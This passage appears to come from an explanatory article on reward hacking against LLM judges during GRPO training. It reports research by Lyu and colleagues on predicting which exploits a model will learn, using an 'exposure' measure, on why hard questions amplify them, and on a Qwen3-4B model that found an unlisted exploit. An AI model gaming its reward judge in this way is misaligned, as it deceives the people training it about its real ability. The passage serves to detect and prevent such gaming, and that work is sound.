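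After the Qwen3-4B case, Su switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and hasn't seen another exploit since. This is encouraging, but the new judge scores both training and evaluation, so the scores alone wouldn't show whether a model had learned to fool it.

### Finding likely exploits before training

An evaluator with limited time can look for the most likely exploits in advance. A judge's overall accuracy isn't a good guide. Lyu and colleagues compared two related judges on hard questions, with three training runs each. The more accurate judge, at 97.9%, was the one that models exploited in all three runs, compared with one run for the other, at 93.3%. (Both figures are balanced accuracy on the original model's answers.)

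They found that a better predictor is exposure, the number of rewards that an exploit can be expected to earn in each training step:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{rate of use} \times \text{acceptance rate}$$

Here $N = 256$ is the number of responses per step. If the model uses a pattern in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 6. If the model uses a pattern in only 0.3% of its responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the exposure is about 0.7. The first pattern is the greater danger, although the judge is better at spotting it.

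Exploitation occurred in 12 of the main experiment's 36 runs, which covered seven judges. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one with the highest acceptance rate came first in only 6. Every case involved hard questions. When a judge accepts about 20% of the answers in a group, GRPO gives each accepted answer an advantage of nearly 2, compared with about 0.7 when the judge accepts 65%. GRPO therefore reinforces exploits more strongly on questions the model usually can't solve, so those questions are the best place to look for them.

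These runs also relied on planted exploits. Lyu and colleagues replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples with examples of 14 known exploit patterns. Three runs without the planted examples showed no exploitation in 300 steps, and the original model had used any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses. The calculation can rank exploits the evaluator already knows, but a model may find one that isn't on the list, as Qwen3-4B did. The independent score is therefore still needed during training, even when exposure is low for every known pattern.
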